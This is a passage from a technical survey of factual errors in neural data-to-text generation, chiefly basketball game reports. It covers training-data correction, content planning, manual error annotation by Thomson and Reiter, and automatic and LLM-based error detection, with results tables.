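Correcting the lists also raised the number of different lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362, and a network may do better because it has more varied examples. Dušek and colleagues think that accuracy explains the gain, but they planned further experiments to separate the two effects. The error rate of a second network with a different design fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so clean data can't make up for a network that handles its input badly.

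The method is easy to apply to eight attributes whose wording varies little, but the script still made at least one mistake in 39 of 200 pairs that the researchers checked by hand.

### Planning before writing

Traditional systems chose and ordered the facts in one step and wrote sentences in another. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, brought that division back inside a neural network. The first stage points to records in the table one after another, for example the Celtics' 105 points, then the Pacers' 99, then Isaiah Thomas's 23. The second stage writes the report, and it can attend to and copy from only the records in this plan. With r for the table, z for a plan and y for the report, the model is

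p(y | r) = Σ p(z | r) × p(y | r, z)

where the sum runs over possible plans. In practice, the program searches for the most probable plan and writes from that one.

Nobody had written plans for the RotoWire reports, so the researchers used Wiseman and colleagues' extraction program to derive them from the human-written reports. The order of the facts in each report became its plan for training.

On the test games, relation generation precision rose from 74.8% to 87.5%, and BLEU rose from 14.19 to 16.50. Human raters saw a smaller change. They counted 0.90 contradicted facts per planned sentence, compared with 1.09 for the best 2017 network and 0.28 for human reports. The planned sentences also contained more supported facts than the 2017 network's, 4.90 against 3.19, so the share of contradicted facts fell from about 25% to 16%.

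The researchers also gave the writing stage the plans recovered from the human reports instead of the model's own plans. Precision on the development games rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. About one extracted fact in nine was still wrong, so most of the remaining errors came from the writing stage or from the extraction program misreading its text, not from the choice of facts.

Puduppully and Lapata later planned whole paragraphs, an approach they call macro planning. In RotoWire, about 92% of paragraphs concern one player or a pair of players, sometimes with their teams. The program lists the possible paragraphs of this kind, each with all the statistics for its players and teams. One network selects and orders these paragraphs, and a second, trained separately, writes the report from the selected statistics. Precision reached 97.6%, compared with 81.3% for a version that received the teams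 and the four best players without a plan, so the plan accounts for most of the gain.

Macro planning made some reports shorter, mainly in the opening paragraph, and this lowered BLEU. It also struggled with long inputs. In baseball, where a plan averages about 3,100 words or word pieces, one report said a batter got a hit off Alan Embree, but the pitcher was Joe Blanton. Embree pitched in the next play. Puduppully and Lapata think the network spread its attention too thinly over the plan.

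### Reading the table one player at a time

Many networks received the table as one long list of records, which hides where one player's statistics end and the next player's begin. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues argued in *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) that losing these boundaries hurts accuracy. Their network first processes each player's or team's records separately, producing one vector for each, and then compares the vectors.

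Attention also works in two steps. Before each word, the network gives every player or team i a weight αᵢ, and gives each record j of that player or team a weight βᵢⱼ. The vector it uses to choose the word is

c = Σᵢ αᵢ (Σⱼ βᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the vector for the record. Suppose that after "Mike Conley scored" the network puts 0.9 of the weight on Conley and 0.1 on Gasol, and for both players puts 0.9 on points. Conley's points then get a weight of 0.81 and Gasol's 0.09. The network can still mix up the two players, but choosing the player is now a separate step from choosing the statistic. In a variant, the second weight depends only on the type of record, on the theory that writers report a player's points whatever the total is.

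Puduppully and Lapata compared this design with their own and with older systems. Raters counted the facts in sentences from 20 games.

| System | Relation generation precision | BLEU | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | – | – | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| Template | 99.9% | 8.46 | 7.57 | 0.08 |
| Conditional copy, improved | 82.6% | 14.99 | 3.92 | 0.91 |
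| Hierarchical | 89.5% | 17.16 | 5.08 | 0.67 |
| Macro planning | 97.6% | 15.46 | 4.00 | 0.27 |

The hierarchical network had the highest BLEU score but more than twice as many contradictions as macro planning. Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues later had annotators mark errors in whole reports, and macro planning with a simple fixed plan again did significantly better than the hierarchical network.

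Macro planning's 0.27 is the only neural result that didn't differ significantly from the human reports. But the raters were told to ignore facts that the table neither supports nor refutes, so the count leaves out inventions, which are the errors that divergence encourages.

### Telling the system which cells to describe

Parikh and colleagues no longer left the choice of facts to the network. *ToTTo* (2020) introduces their data set of Wikipedia tables, in which certain cells are highlighted and the system has to describe those cells. As *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) explains, the system receives the highlighted cells and some context, such as the table's title. The data set has about 120,000 training examples, compared with a few thousand in RotoWire. Annotators revised existing sentences in several rounds so that the reference texts wouldn't contain facts from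 outside the data.

Highlighting the cells to be described removes two sources of error in principle, since the network neither searches hundreds of records nor learns from sentences the data doesn't support. But a newspaper that wants a report on every game would need a person or another program to highlight the cells each time.

The highlighting was also unreliable. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports that the inputs often have faults and that the highlighted cells do not always include those a description needs. The reference then again contains a fact that the input lacks. The researchers therefore corrected the inputs to reduce errors in the output, much as Dušek and colleagues had done with restaurant data.

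### A pretrained model with a checker

The networks described so far learned to write only from data-to-text examples. DataTuner, the system in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, starts from GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large collection of web text. DataTuner's developers trained GPT-2 further on pairs of data and text, and added markers to the input to show what kind of item each word belongs to.

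A second pretrained model then checks the output. To train this checker, the developers automatically damaged correct texts by deleting a sentence, repeating one, inserting one from another example or swapping a value for another from the same data. The checker learned to tell these faults from one another and from accurate texts. DataTuner produces several candidate texts and favors those that the checker labels accurate.

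They tested it on four data sets. WebNLG consists of triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Aarhus, leader name, Jacob Bundsgaard). LDC2017T10 represents the meaning of sentences as graphs, ViGGO covers conversations about video games, and the fourth is the cleaned restaurant data. The table shows the percentage of texts that the checker labelled accurate.

| System | WebNLG | LDC2017T10 | ViGGO | Cleaned E2E |
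|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 50.5 | 62.4 | 92.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-2 with further training | 73.6 | 65.8 | 91.7 | 98.9 |
| With markers | 81.4 | 70.5 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| With markers and checker | 91.7 | 81.8 | 97.2 | 99.3 |
| Human texts | 94.7 | 93.1 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The last gain is partly circular, because the same checker chose the texts and scored them. Under a separate check based on hand-written rules, DataTuner scored higher with the checker than without it on WebNLG (58.1% against 54.1%) but lower on ViGGO (74.5% against 82.3%). The rules were also flawed, as they accepted only 41.2% of the human-written texts in WebNLG. The developers labelled 120 texts from each data set by hand, and the checker agreed with their labels 87.5% to 92.5% of the time, more often than the rules did on every data set that had them.

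DataTuner assumes that someone has already chosen the facts, so it has no means of turning a whole box score into a game report.

### What later models confirmed and replaced

The best evidence that faulty training texts cause errors is still the work of Wang and of Dušek and colleagues, who changed the texts and measured the result. Larger models didn't escape the problem entirely. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) fine-tuned twelve language models, with between 0.14 and 13 billion parameters each, on five data sets. For six of these models and three of the data sets, they also divided the test examples into five groups by how far the reference text departed from the data. All six models scored lower on consistency as the divergence rose, though the larger model in each family scored higher throughout.

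Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The automatic measures compared the generated text mainly with the reference and not with the data, so a text that kept strictly to the data would lose points whenever the reference added something that wasn't in the data. Human evaluators, who did use the data, found incorrect or irrelevant facts in 12% to 17% of texts from the largest Llama 2 model and in 23% to 37% of texts from the smallest T5 model.

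A language model that works from instructions alone doesn't need pairs of tables and reports, so faults in those pairs can't cause errors in the same way. The faults still matter to anyone who fine-tunes a model on such pairs.

Pretraining made some of the special designs unnecessary early on. Several earlier systems for LDC2017T10 had components built to process graphs, but GPT-2, given the graph as a line of text, scored 35.6 BLEU against 31.8 for the best of them. Hierarchical encoders and copy mechanisms have also largely become unnecessary, because a language model processes a table as text and reproduces its values without a separate mechanism.

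In 2023, Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues suggested keeping planning in a simpler form, replacing the trained planner with instructions to a language model, one for each sentence, with the relevant data attached. They thought a program would have to select the data first, because even GPT-4 couldn't take in everything that might be useful. Models can now take in more, as the full game logs in *Input Matters* show.

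The easiest way to supply missing sums is still to calculate them in ordinary code. Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues included the first-half score in the data for the game in Miami, so their system could copy the 72. A current language model can add 31 and 41 itself, but having the sum in the table also lets a checker compare the text with it.

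## Counting the errors by hand, 2020 to 2023

Researchers judged the repairs described above mainly by relation generation precision and by raters' counts of contradicted facts in single sentences. Neither measures the number of errors in a whole report. Others asked people to rate a text's accuracy on a scale, but such ratings don't show which statements are wrong, and Reiter (2020, *Evaluating Accuracy*) suspected that they are less meaningful for long texts. Thomson and Reiter, at the University of Aberdeen, instead paid people to mark every mistake in a report. They wanted a count reliable enough to test cheaper methods against.

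### How the annotators worked

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk. At first, many workers spent little time on the task and returned poor annotations or none. This stopped when the researchers limited recruitment to workers whom Amazon rates as reliable and who held a US bachelor's degree.

Each candidate then took a test, which required finding at least 14 of the 20 errors that the researchers had already found in a report. The pass mark was no higher because some errors are partly a matter of opinion, such as whether a team "dominated". Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work. The other three passed and marked all the machine-written reports in the experiments of 2020 and 2021. They were men between 30 and 60 who regularly watched or played basketball.

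The annotators received each report as a Word document, with links to the game's statistics on Basketball Reference. They highlighted every wrong word or phrase, assigned it to one of the six categories described earlier (number, name, word, context, not checkable, other), and wrote a correction or an explanation. To limit the work, the researchers told them to look back no further than four games. They marked claims that required looking further back, such as season averages, as "not checkable".

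Many false sentences can be corrected in more than one way. "Marc Gasol scored 24 points and had 11 assists" gives Gasol the figures of his teammate Mike Conley. An annotator could change both numbers, which counts as two errors, or change the name, which counts as one. Annotators had to choose the smallest number of corrections.

The rule is hard to apply to badly garbled sentences. One report on a game between the Toronto Raptors and the Miami Heat credited a nonexistent Raptor, "Dwyane Dragic", with 22 points off the bench. Two annotators decided the sentence was about Goran Dragić, who did score 22 points, but as a starter for Miami. They marked seven errors. The third decided it was about Toronto's Lou Williams and marked nine.

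A researcher then combined the three sets of marks into one list, keeping the errors that at least two annotators had found. If two annotators had noticed the same problem but marked it differently, the researcher kept the simpler version. If an annotator had broken a rule, for example by marking "30-20" as one error when both numbers were wrong, the researcher applied the rule. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per text, but this raised the cost without changing the results much.

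Each annotator earned $8 per report for 20 to 25 minutes' work. With Amazon's 20% fee, three annotators cost $28.80 for a 300-word report, which the researchers round to $30. The work also took about half an hour of a researcher's time.

### The first count

The first experiment, in July 2020, covered 21 reports, seven from each of three networks: the conditional copy network of 2017, the planning network of 2018 and the hierarchical network of 2019. The reports averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 errors in them, about 20 per report or seven per 100 words.

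Of these errors, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. There were also 19 context errors, 6 statements that nobody could check and 3 errors of other kinds. For the remaining 21, the annotators agreed that something was wrong but no two chose the same category.

Agreement on categories was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement that chance would produce. All three annotators gave the same verdict on about two-thirds of the number errors and 71% of the name errors, but on only 29 of the 80 word errors. In most disagreements, one annotator had left an error unmarked, and the researchers who reviewed these cases usually concluded that the annotator had missed it.

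The conditional copy network averaged 20.3 errors per report, the planning network 20.9 and the hierarchical network 15.0. These figures are a weak basis for ranking the networks. Each network described different games, because the researchers wanted varied texts and weren't trying to compare systems. With only seven reports per network, one very bad report could also shift an average.

### Ninety reports

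In January and March 2021, the same annotators marked another 69 reports from the three networks. The full corpus has 90 reports, 30 from each network, and 1,836 errors. For a contest between error detectors, Thomson and Reiter gave entrants 60 of the reports for training and kept 30 for the test.

They left out games that were also in the networks' training or development data, an overlap in RotoWire noted above. Thomson and Reiter (2022), in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, explain that a network memorises the human reports it has seen, so its reports on those games would be about as accurate as human ones.

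That paper treats the three rounds of marking as repeats of one experiment and compares the average number of errors per report.

| Round | Reports | Conditional copy | Planning | Hierarchical | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 21 | 21.57 | 21.86 | 15.43 | 19.62 |
| January 2021 | 39 | 25.54 | 17.77 | 18.38 | 20.56 |
| March 2021 | 30 | 26.60 | 18.90 | 16.70 | 20.73 |

(The July figures differ slightly from those published in 2020, which seem to leave out the errors without an agreed category.)

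The overall average hardly changed between rounds, so "about 20 errors per report" is a reliable figure for these networks as a group. Their ranking was less stable. In July the planning network seemed no better than the conditional copy network, but in the two later rounds it made about eight fewer errors per report. It did slightly better than the hierarchical network in January and worse in the other two rounds.

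No report in the corpus was free of errors, and few had under ten. In rare cases a single report had 50 or more.

The scores that the networks' developers had published implied fewer errors than these counts. The planning and hierarchical networks both had a relation generation precision above 87%, which suggests that about one fact in eight was wrong, but they averaged 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report over the whole corpus. Part of the difference arises because, as described earlier, that measure misses some errors, such as misused words.

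### The commonest mistakes

The 60 training reports contain 474 number errors, 334 word errors and 317 name errors, along with 51 context errors, 37 uncheckable statements and one piece of nonsense.

Some of the wrong numbers are miscopied, and others, such as half-time scores, are miscalculated. Thomson and Reiter found both kinds to be common but didn't publish a count of each. They counted 270 wrong numbers in digits, 130 spelled out as words, 34 uses of "a" or "an" to mean one, and 26 ordinals, often in claims about consecutive games.

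Among the name errors, 162 were wrong teams, 128 were wrong days of the week, and only 21 were wrong players. Many came from sentences without supporting data, such as the guesses about upcoming games described earlier. When the researchers divided each report into ten equal parts, name errors rose sharply in the last part, because reports usually end with the teams' next games. The other kinds of error were spread fairly evenly, so the networks didn't get steadily worse as they wrote. Cutting the closing sentence or supplying the schedule would have removed a good share of the wrong names.

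The networks misused "double-double" more often than any other word with a clear definition, with 23 cases in 60 reports. A programmer can write the definition given earlier as a rule of a line or two, but the networks had to infer it from examples and seldom got it right.

The more ambiguous word "led" accounted for 40 errors, but all three annotators agreed that most of these uses were wrong. *Input Matters*, which later applied the same method to reports by language models, split word errors into those that a reader can check and opinions without support in the data.

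Of the 51 context errors, 50 involved a player, and the wording typically put him on the wrong team. The hierarchical network made the most context errors and the fewest number errors. Thomson and Reiter suggest that it had learned to keep each player's statistics together, which made it worse at ordering the players.

### Checking the annotators

Thomson and colleagues tested the list of 1,836 errors in their 2023 journal paper. They accepted 1,040 without a further check because all three annotators had marked exactly the same words and chosen the same category. They showed the other 796 to four people, who judged whether each was an error.

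| Verdict of the four checkers | Errors | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| All four said it was an error | 702 | 88.2% |
| Three of four said it was | 57 | 7.2% |
| Two against two | 13 | 1.6% |
| Three of four said it was not | 11 | 1.4% |
| All four said it was not | 13 | 1.6% |

A majority confirmed about 98% of the listed errors, all but 37. The check was not fully independent, because three of the four checkers were the original annotators. The researchers had tried to recruit more new people, but two withdrew before starting. The researchers didn't tell the returning annotators what they had marked the first time.

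The paper also gives each annotator's recall, the share of errors on the final list that the annotator had found. The three scored 82%, 87% and 82%, and any two together found at least 95%. The figure for pairs is less impressive than it looks, because an error normally got onto the list only if two of the three had found it, so any pair was almost bound to include someone who had. Errors that only one person noticed, or that all three missed, don't lower anyone's recall.

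Precision, the share of an annotator's marks that were real errors, was between 92% and 98%, so a single annotator rarely reports a false error. A single annotator does miss some real errors.

Because of these results, Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues used one annotator per text in their own 2023 experiment and spent the money on more texts. Seven versions of three systems each described the same 35 games, which gave 245 reports and removed the main weakness of the earlier comparison. Annotators could now check claims against the whole season. The two versions that followed a simple fixed plan made significantly fewer errors than the other five, but they were still far from error-free. The paper prints one marked-up report from these two versions, on the Thunder's win in Miami, in which the annotator found eight errors, including a claim that the Heat held the Heat to 45% shooting.

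### Errors in human reports

To find out how many errors professional writers make, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan had five annotators mark 40 of the human-written RotoWire reports in the same way. Three of them checked each report.

The researchers expected few mistakes and worried that the annotators might stop paying attention, so they planted some. In each report they picked 8 to 12 sentences at random and put one error into each where they could. They swapped a player for a teammate, changed a number by up to 30%, or replaced a word with its opposite, such as "win" with "loss". At least two annotators found 94% of the 355 planted errors. This is a fairer test of recall than the one above, because the researchers knew where the errors were. But the planted errors were simple, so the result is only weak evidence of how well annotators find garbled sentences or misleading contexts.

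Apart from the planted errors, the annotators found 63 real ones, an average of 1.58 per report. The table compares these with the errors of the three networks, excluding the 37 that the checkers did not uphold. Its figures are averages per report.

| Writer | Number | Name | Word | Context | Not checkable | Total without "not checkable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copy | 10.33 | 6.50 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 23.30 |
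| Planning | 7.50 | 5.67 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 17.87 |
| Hierarchical | 4.67 | 5.53 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 16.00 |
| Human reporters | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 1.58 |

The best of the three networks made about ten times as many errors as the human writers. The last column excludes uncheckable statements because they mean different things in human and generated text. A reporter who describes a player's form over the season, for example, has probably looked it up, while a network without the data has no basis for the description.

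The new count also suggests that the 2017 figure for human reports, 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence, was too high. The 40 reports had 63 errors in 556 sentences, or 0.11 per sentence, which is close to the 0.07 that raters found in the macro planning study.

Most of the human errors were wrong numbers, and many looked like misreadings, such as a figure taken from the next row or column of the table. A report on the Charlotte Hornets' win over the Indiana Pacers in March 2017 says that Nicolas Batum played 43 minutes, when he played 34. It also describes both Kemba Walker's 28 points and Paul George's 36 as "game-high". Other cases are debatable. One writer called the Pacers "desperate", and the annotators objected that the team had won half its games and still had 19 to play.

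### How many errors are too many

Thomson and Reiter wrote in 2020 that sports reports would almost certainly need to average less than one error each to be publishable, and that one error in ten reports would be a better target. For medical reports that support clinical decisions, they put the limit at about one error in a thousand reports.

These numbers are the researchers' own judgements. The researchers had not asked readers, editors or doctors how many errors they would accept, or studied what happened when a text contained errors.

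Professional writers average 1.58 errors, which is over the sports limit of one, yet RotoWire published their reports. Reiter (2022) soon withdrew the limit in *Humans make mistakes too*, adding "mea culpa: I wrote this sentence". He suggested that a generator should be at least as accurate as a human writer, but thought readers might hold machines to a higher standard. Companies that sell such systems seem to share that worry. *INLG* (Reiter, 2021), an account of a conference on language generation, reports an industry panel's view that users build up trust in a system slowly and lose it very quickly when it makes mistakes. Some customers ask to see every text that a system could produce, which is possible with templates but not with a neural network.

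A limit on the number of errors also treats them all alike. If a player has nine rebounds, reporting eight or ten is an equally large error, but only ten could wrongly give him a double-double. Errors in medicine differ more in importance. *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a study of consultation notes in which doctors separated critical errors, such as a mistake about whether the patient is vomiting, from non-critical ones, such as a mistake about whether the patient's wife is vomiting. The limit also depends on who sees the text first, because a doctor who corrects a draft can catch errors that would reach the reader of an automatic report.

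Doctors don't meet the medical limit in at least one related task. Doctors correcting colleagues' notes on consultations with an actor playing the patient marked an average of 1.3 incorrect statements per note, according to Reiter's 2022 article. Some of these marks were the correctors' mistakes, and others concerned inferences that were likely but not certain.

Showing that a system meets the limit would also be expensive. If a system made one error per thousand reports, testers who checked a thousand reports would find no errors more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 reports in a row without an error. At $30 per report, the price for basketball, this would cost $90,000. Thomson and Reiter also doubt that crowd workers could check medical texts at all.

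## Automatic detection of factual errors, 2017 to 2026

Marking errors by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers who compare many systems usually count errors with software. Most published error rates therefore include only the errors that a program can detect. The errors it misses make the system look more accurate than it is, and readers cannot tell from the results that any are missing.

### Relation generation precision against the hand counts

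Relation generation precision is the share of extracted facts that match a record, so it doesn't count errors in claims the program fails to extract. Suppose a report makes 30 factual claims, and the program extracts 20 of them and finds a matching record for 18. The score is 90%, even if the ten claims it did not extract are all false.

Thomson and Reiter used their first 21 hand-marked reports to measure how many errors the metric misses. They ran an extended version of the extraction program, which could also check days of the week and each team's next opponent. They counted an error as found even if the annotator had corrected one wrong name where the program reported several wrong numbers.

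| Type of error | Errors marked by hand | Share that the program found | Share of its reports that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 34.3% | 57.1% |
| Name | 105 | 38.8% | 75.5% |
| Word, context, not checkable, other | 108 | None | – |

(Another 21 errors had no agreed category.)

The program can't report the types in the last row, because the facts it extracts contain only names and numbers. These shares amount to about 104 of the 418 errors, or one in four.

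Developers had published scores above 90% for some systems of this kind. The hierarchical network, which scored 89.5% in the comparison of planning systems described earlier, averaged 15 errors per report in this experiment. Many of the errors the program missed concerned facts that the table doesn't hold in the same form. One report gave the Toronto Raptors a 64–52 half-time lead over the Miami Heat, but the program had no half-time record to compare this with. Another credited Miami's Hassan Whiteside with 37 points over two games, when he had scored 33. The program had no data on the earlier game.

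### PARENT: comparing a text with the table and the reference

Metrics such as BLEU have a different weakness, because they compare a text only with the reference. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, studied WikiBio, a data set that pairs fact tables from Wikipedia with short biographies. They found that 62% of the references included information that wasn't in the table. Their metric, PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table), compares a text with both the reference and the table.

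An n-gram is a run of n words. PARENT gives each n-gram g in the generated text full credit if the reference also contains it. Otherwise g earns partial credit w(g), which in the simplest version is the share of its words that occur in the table. The precision for runs of n words is

Eₙ = Σ [P(g) + (1 − P(g)) × w(g)] × count(g) / Σ count(g)

where P(g) is the share of g's occurrences that the reference matches, and count(g) is how often g occurs in the generated text. The program combines the values for n = 1 to 4 with a geometric mean, as BLEU does.

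Recall also has two parts. The first is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the text, with each n-gram weighted by w(g) so that facts missing from the table count for little. The second is the share of the table's content that appears in the text. The final score combines precision and recall.

One example is Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle. In the reference text, he plays in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table doesn't list a band. Three candidate texts give his name and dates correctly but end differently.

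| Ending | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false text first because it shares "in the" and "band" with the reference. PARENT gives "Grateful" no credit, and it gives "Washington" full credit based on the table alone. It gives "from Seattle" half credit because only one of the two words is in the table.

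PARENT ranks the three texts correctly, but the false one still scores 0.76, and the score doesn't show where the error is. The word-matching version would also work badly on a box score. "Mike Conley scored 18 points" would earn as much credit from the table as the correct 24, because Marc Gasol's row contains an 18. This problem matters less in WikiBio, where each table describes one person.

Dhingra and colleagues collected human judgements of 16 systems on 1,100 tables and found that PARENT matched these judgements more closely than BLEU did. PARENT did about as well as a version of the extraction method they adapted to WikiBio, and was easier to use. A later variant, PARENT-T, ignores the reference and uses only the table, according to the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022).

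### Checking whether the data imply the text

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) compared meanings instead of matching words. It used a network trained on natural language inference. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the network estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

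A simple template first turns each triple into a sentence, so that (Blue Spice, eat type, pub) becomes "Blue Spice is a pub". To find omissions, the network then checks whether the generated text entails each fact. To find unsupported content, it checks whether all the facts together entail the generated text.

In one example, the data list Blue Spice as a pub by the river. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

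| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Open | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is by the river | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Fact present |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Unsupported content |

Both errors are real, although the network's probabilities are odd. A pub by the river may well admit children, so the data don't settle the question, but the network assigns most of the probability to contradiction. The method avoids this problem by checking only whether entailment is the most probable label, so it can't distinguish contradictions from inventions.

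On descriptions from the E2E restaurant competition, Dušek and Kasner's method agreed with a hand-written checking script in 93% of cases on whether a text had an error. On the more varied WebNLG triples, it agreed with human raters just over 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner read 100 disagreements from each data set and judged their method right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. Some WebNLG raters, for example, had marked down texts that were accurate but clumsy.

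The method matched expert labels on 98% of one system's restaurant descriptions but only 70% of human-written ones. It also rejected some reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20.

Dušek and Kasner tested only short texts and left long ones to later work. Their check for unsupported content gives a single result for the whole text, so for a game report with 20 errors, it would at best show that something was wrong, but not where.

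### The 2021 contest

Thomson and Reiter's 2021 contest tested error detectors on 30 held-out basketball reports, which contained 622 errors.

*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) had set out how to score the entries. Each entry had to mark the wrong words and assign a category. The organisers would match each mark to an error on the human list, accepting a partial overlap if there was no exact match. In the paper's example, a report says that Denver beat "the Miami Heat on Thursday" and that Jamal Murray had "a game-high 30 points". The human list contains "Miami Heat", "Thursday" and "game-high". An imaginary entry marks all three and also "Jamal Murray", so it finds every error, but only three of its four marks are right.

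Four teams took part. The best automatic entry came from Charles University in Prague and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. A rule-based generator first wrote the facts that follow from the game data as plain sentences. For each sentence in the report, the program picked the generated sentences closest in meaning. A language model trained on the organisers' reports and on artificial errors then compared them with the report's sentence and marked the errors.

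Laval University in Quebec entered a program that highlighted suspicious words and a combined method in which one person read the report with those highlights. The table gives overall recall (the share of the 622 errors found) and precision (the share of marks that were real errors), then recall for each type of error.

| Entry | Recall | Precision | Number | Name | Word | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
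| Laval, program and person | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% | 68% | 75% |
| Charles–Pompeu Fabra | 69% | 76% | 78% | 75% | 51% | 0% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% | 70% | 36% | 35% | 0% |
| Laval, program alone | 50% | 33% | 44% | 59% | 36% | 0% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% | 21% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The Charles–Pompeu Fabra program detected errors far better than relation generation precision did, but it was still a weak substitute for a person. In the average test report, which had 21 errors, it would find 14, miss six or seven, and mark four or five correct phrases as errors. If it marked as many correct phrases in human-written reports, which average fewer than two errors, most of its marks would be false alarms.

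Each original annotator had found 82% to 87% of the errors, and the person working with Laval's highlights found about as many. The comparison favours the original annotators, because the list of errors was compiled from their marks. The highlights mainly saved time, as the organisers judged the combined method much quicker than their own.

### The errors that every program missed

Of the 622 errors, 84 were missed by every automatic entry. Thomson and Reiter sorted these 84 by the kind of sentence they occurred in.

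| Kind of sentence | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Buddy Hield gets the statistics of Eric Gordon |
| Comparison of the teams | 26 | The Nets "out-score" the Kings 28–28 in the first quarter |
| "The only other" player | 14 | "The only other Net to reach double figures in points was Ben McLemore" |
| Facts from outside the game | 11 | An average over earlier games |
| Group of players | 6 | A wrongly described duo |

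To check the sentence about McLemore, a program has to confirm that he played for the Nets and scored at least ten points. It also has to find every other Net who scored at least ten and check that the report has already named them all. The Charles–Pompeu Fabra program checked sentences one at a time, so it couldn't tell which players the report had already named. For the same reason, it found no context errors.

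Errors in plain numbers made up a third of all errors but only 8% of those that every program missed. Thomson and Reiter warned that the kinds of error the programs missed could become a larger share as generators stopped making simple mistakes. A checker's recall on the 2021 reports may therefore overestimate its recall on better-written ones.

### Language models as annotators

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or marks errors in another system's text. It can read the whole report along with the data, and it needs no extraction rules or special training. The prompt contains roughly the instructions a human annotator would get.

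In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same task as crowdworkers, which was to mark errors in 1,200 short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Four language models had written the texts, and two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were also among the six annotators. For each error, the model had to return the wrong words, a category and a reason. The crowdworkers came from the 50 of 230 candidates who passed a test.

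| Annotator | Texts with at least one marked error | Marked errors per text |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 71.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 92.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.1% | 2.1 |
| o3-mini | 64.4% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 1.2 |

All seven rows describe the same texts. DeepSeek-R1 marked errors in just over half of them, and GPT-4o in nearly all. Annotators with similar totals may still have marked different things. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest overlap with the crowdworkers' marks was 0.33, for o3-mini, counting a match only if the category agreed. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers who marked the same text agreed with each other.

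The researchers then examined 108 marks from the models and 108 from the crowdworkers, and judged 52 of the models' marks and 49 of the crowdworkers' fully correct. Some of the models' mistakes came from strictness, such as treating a rounded temperature as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as claiming that the data had no wind speeds when it did. A few times, a model marked a phrase as wrong but gave a reason why it was right.

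The models were about as good as the crowdworkers, but more than half of the crowdworkers' marks were not fully correct. Later checkers upheld about 98% of the errors on the basketball annotators' combined list, so matching a single crowdworker on short texts is a much easier test than matching those annotators.

Kasner and colleagues expect the models to get better at marking errors as their general abilities improve, and newer models have replaced all six. Both models in a trial of different prompts did worse without detailed instructions.

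### Rating a text with a single score

In many studies, judges score a text instead of listing its errors. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), human raters and four language models scored texts written from small sets of triples. Both groups followed the same instructions and used a seven-point scale, with separate scores for omissions and additions.

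The human raters and the models ranked the systems in similar order, but the models gave much higher scores. When rating whether an English text contained only information from the data, the human raters gave the systems average scores from 4.31 to 5.66, while the models gave averages from 5.92 to 6.83. The models often gave the maximum score of seven, which makes it hard to tell good systems apart.

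The main disagreement over accuracy was about a fully rule-based system with stilted sentences, which the models ranked higher than people did. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that the awkward wording led the human raters to mark down its accuracy, much as Dušek and Kasner had found. For this system, the models' accuracy ranking may be more reliable than the human one.

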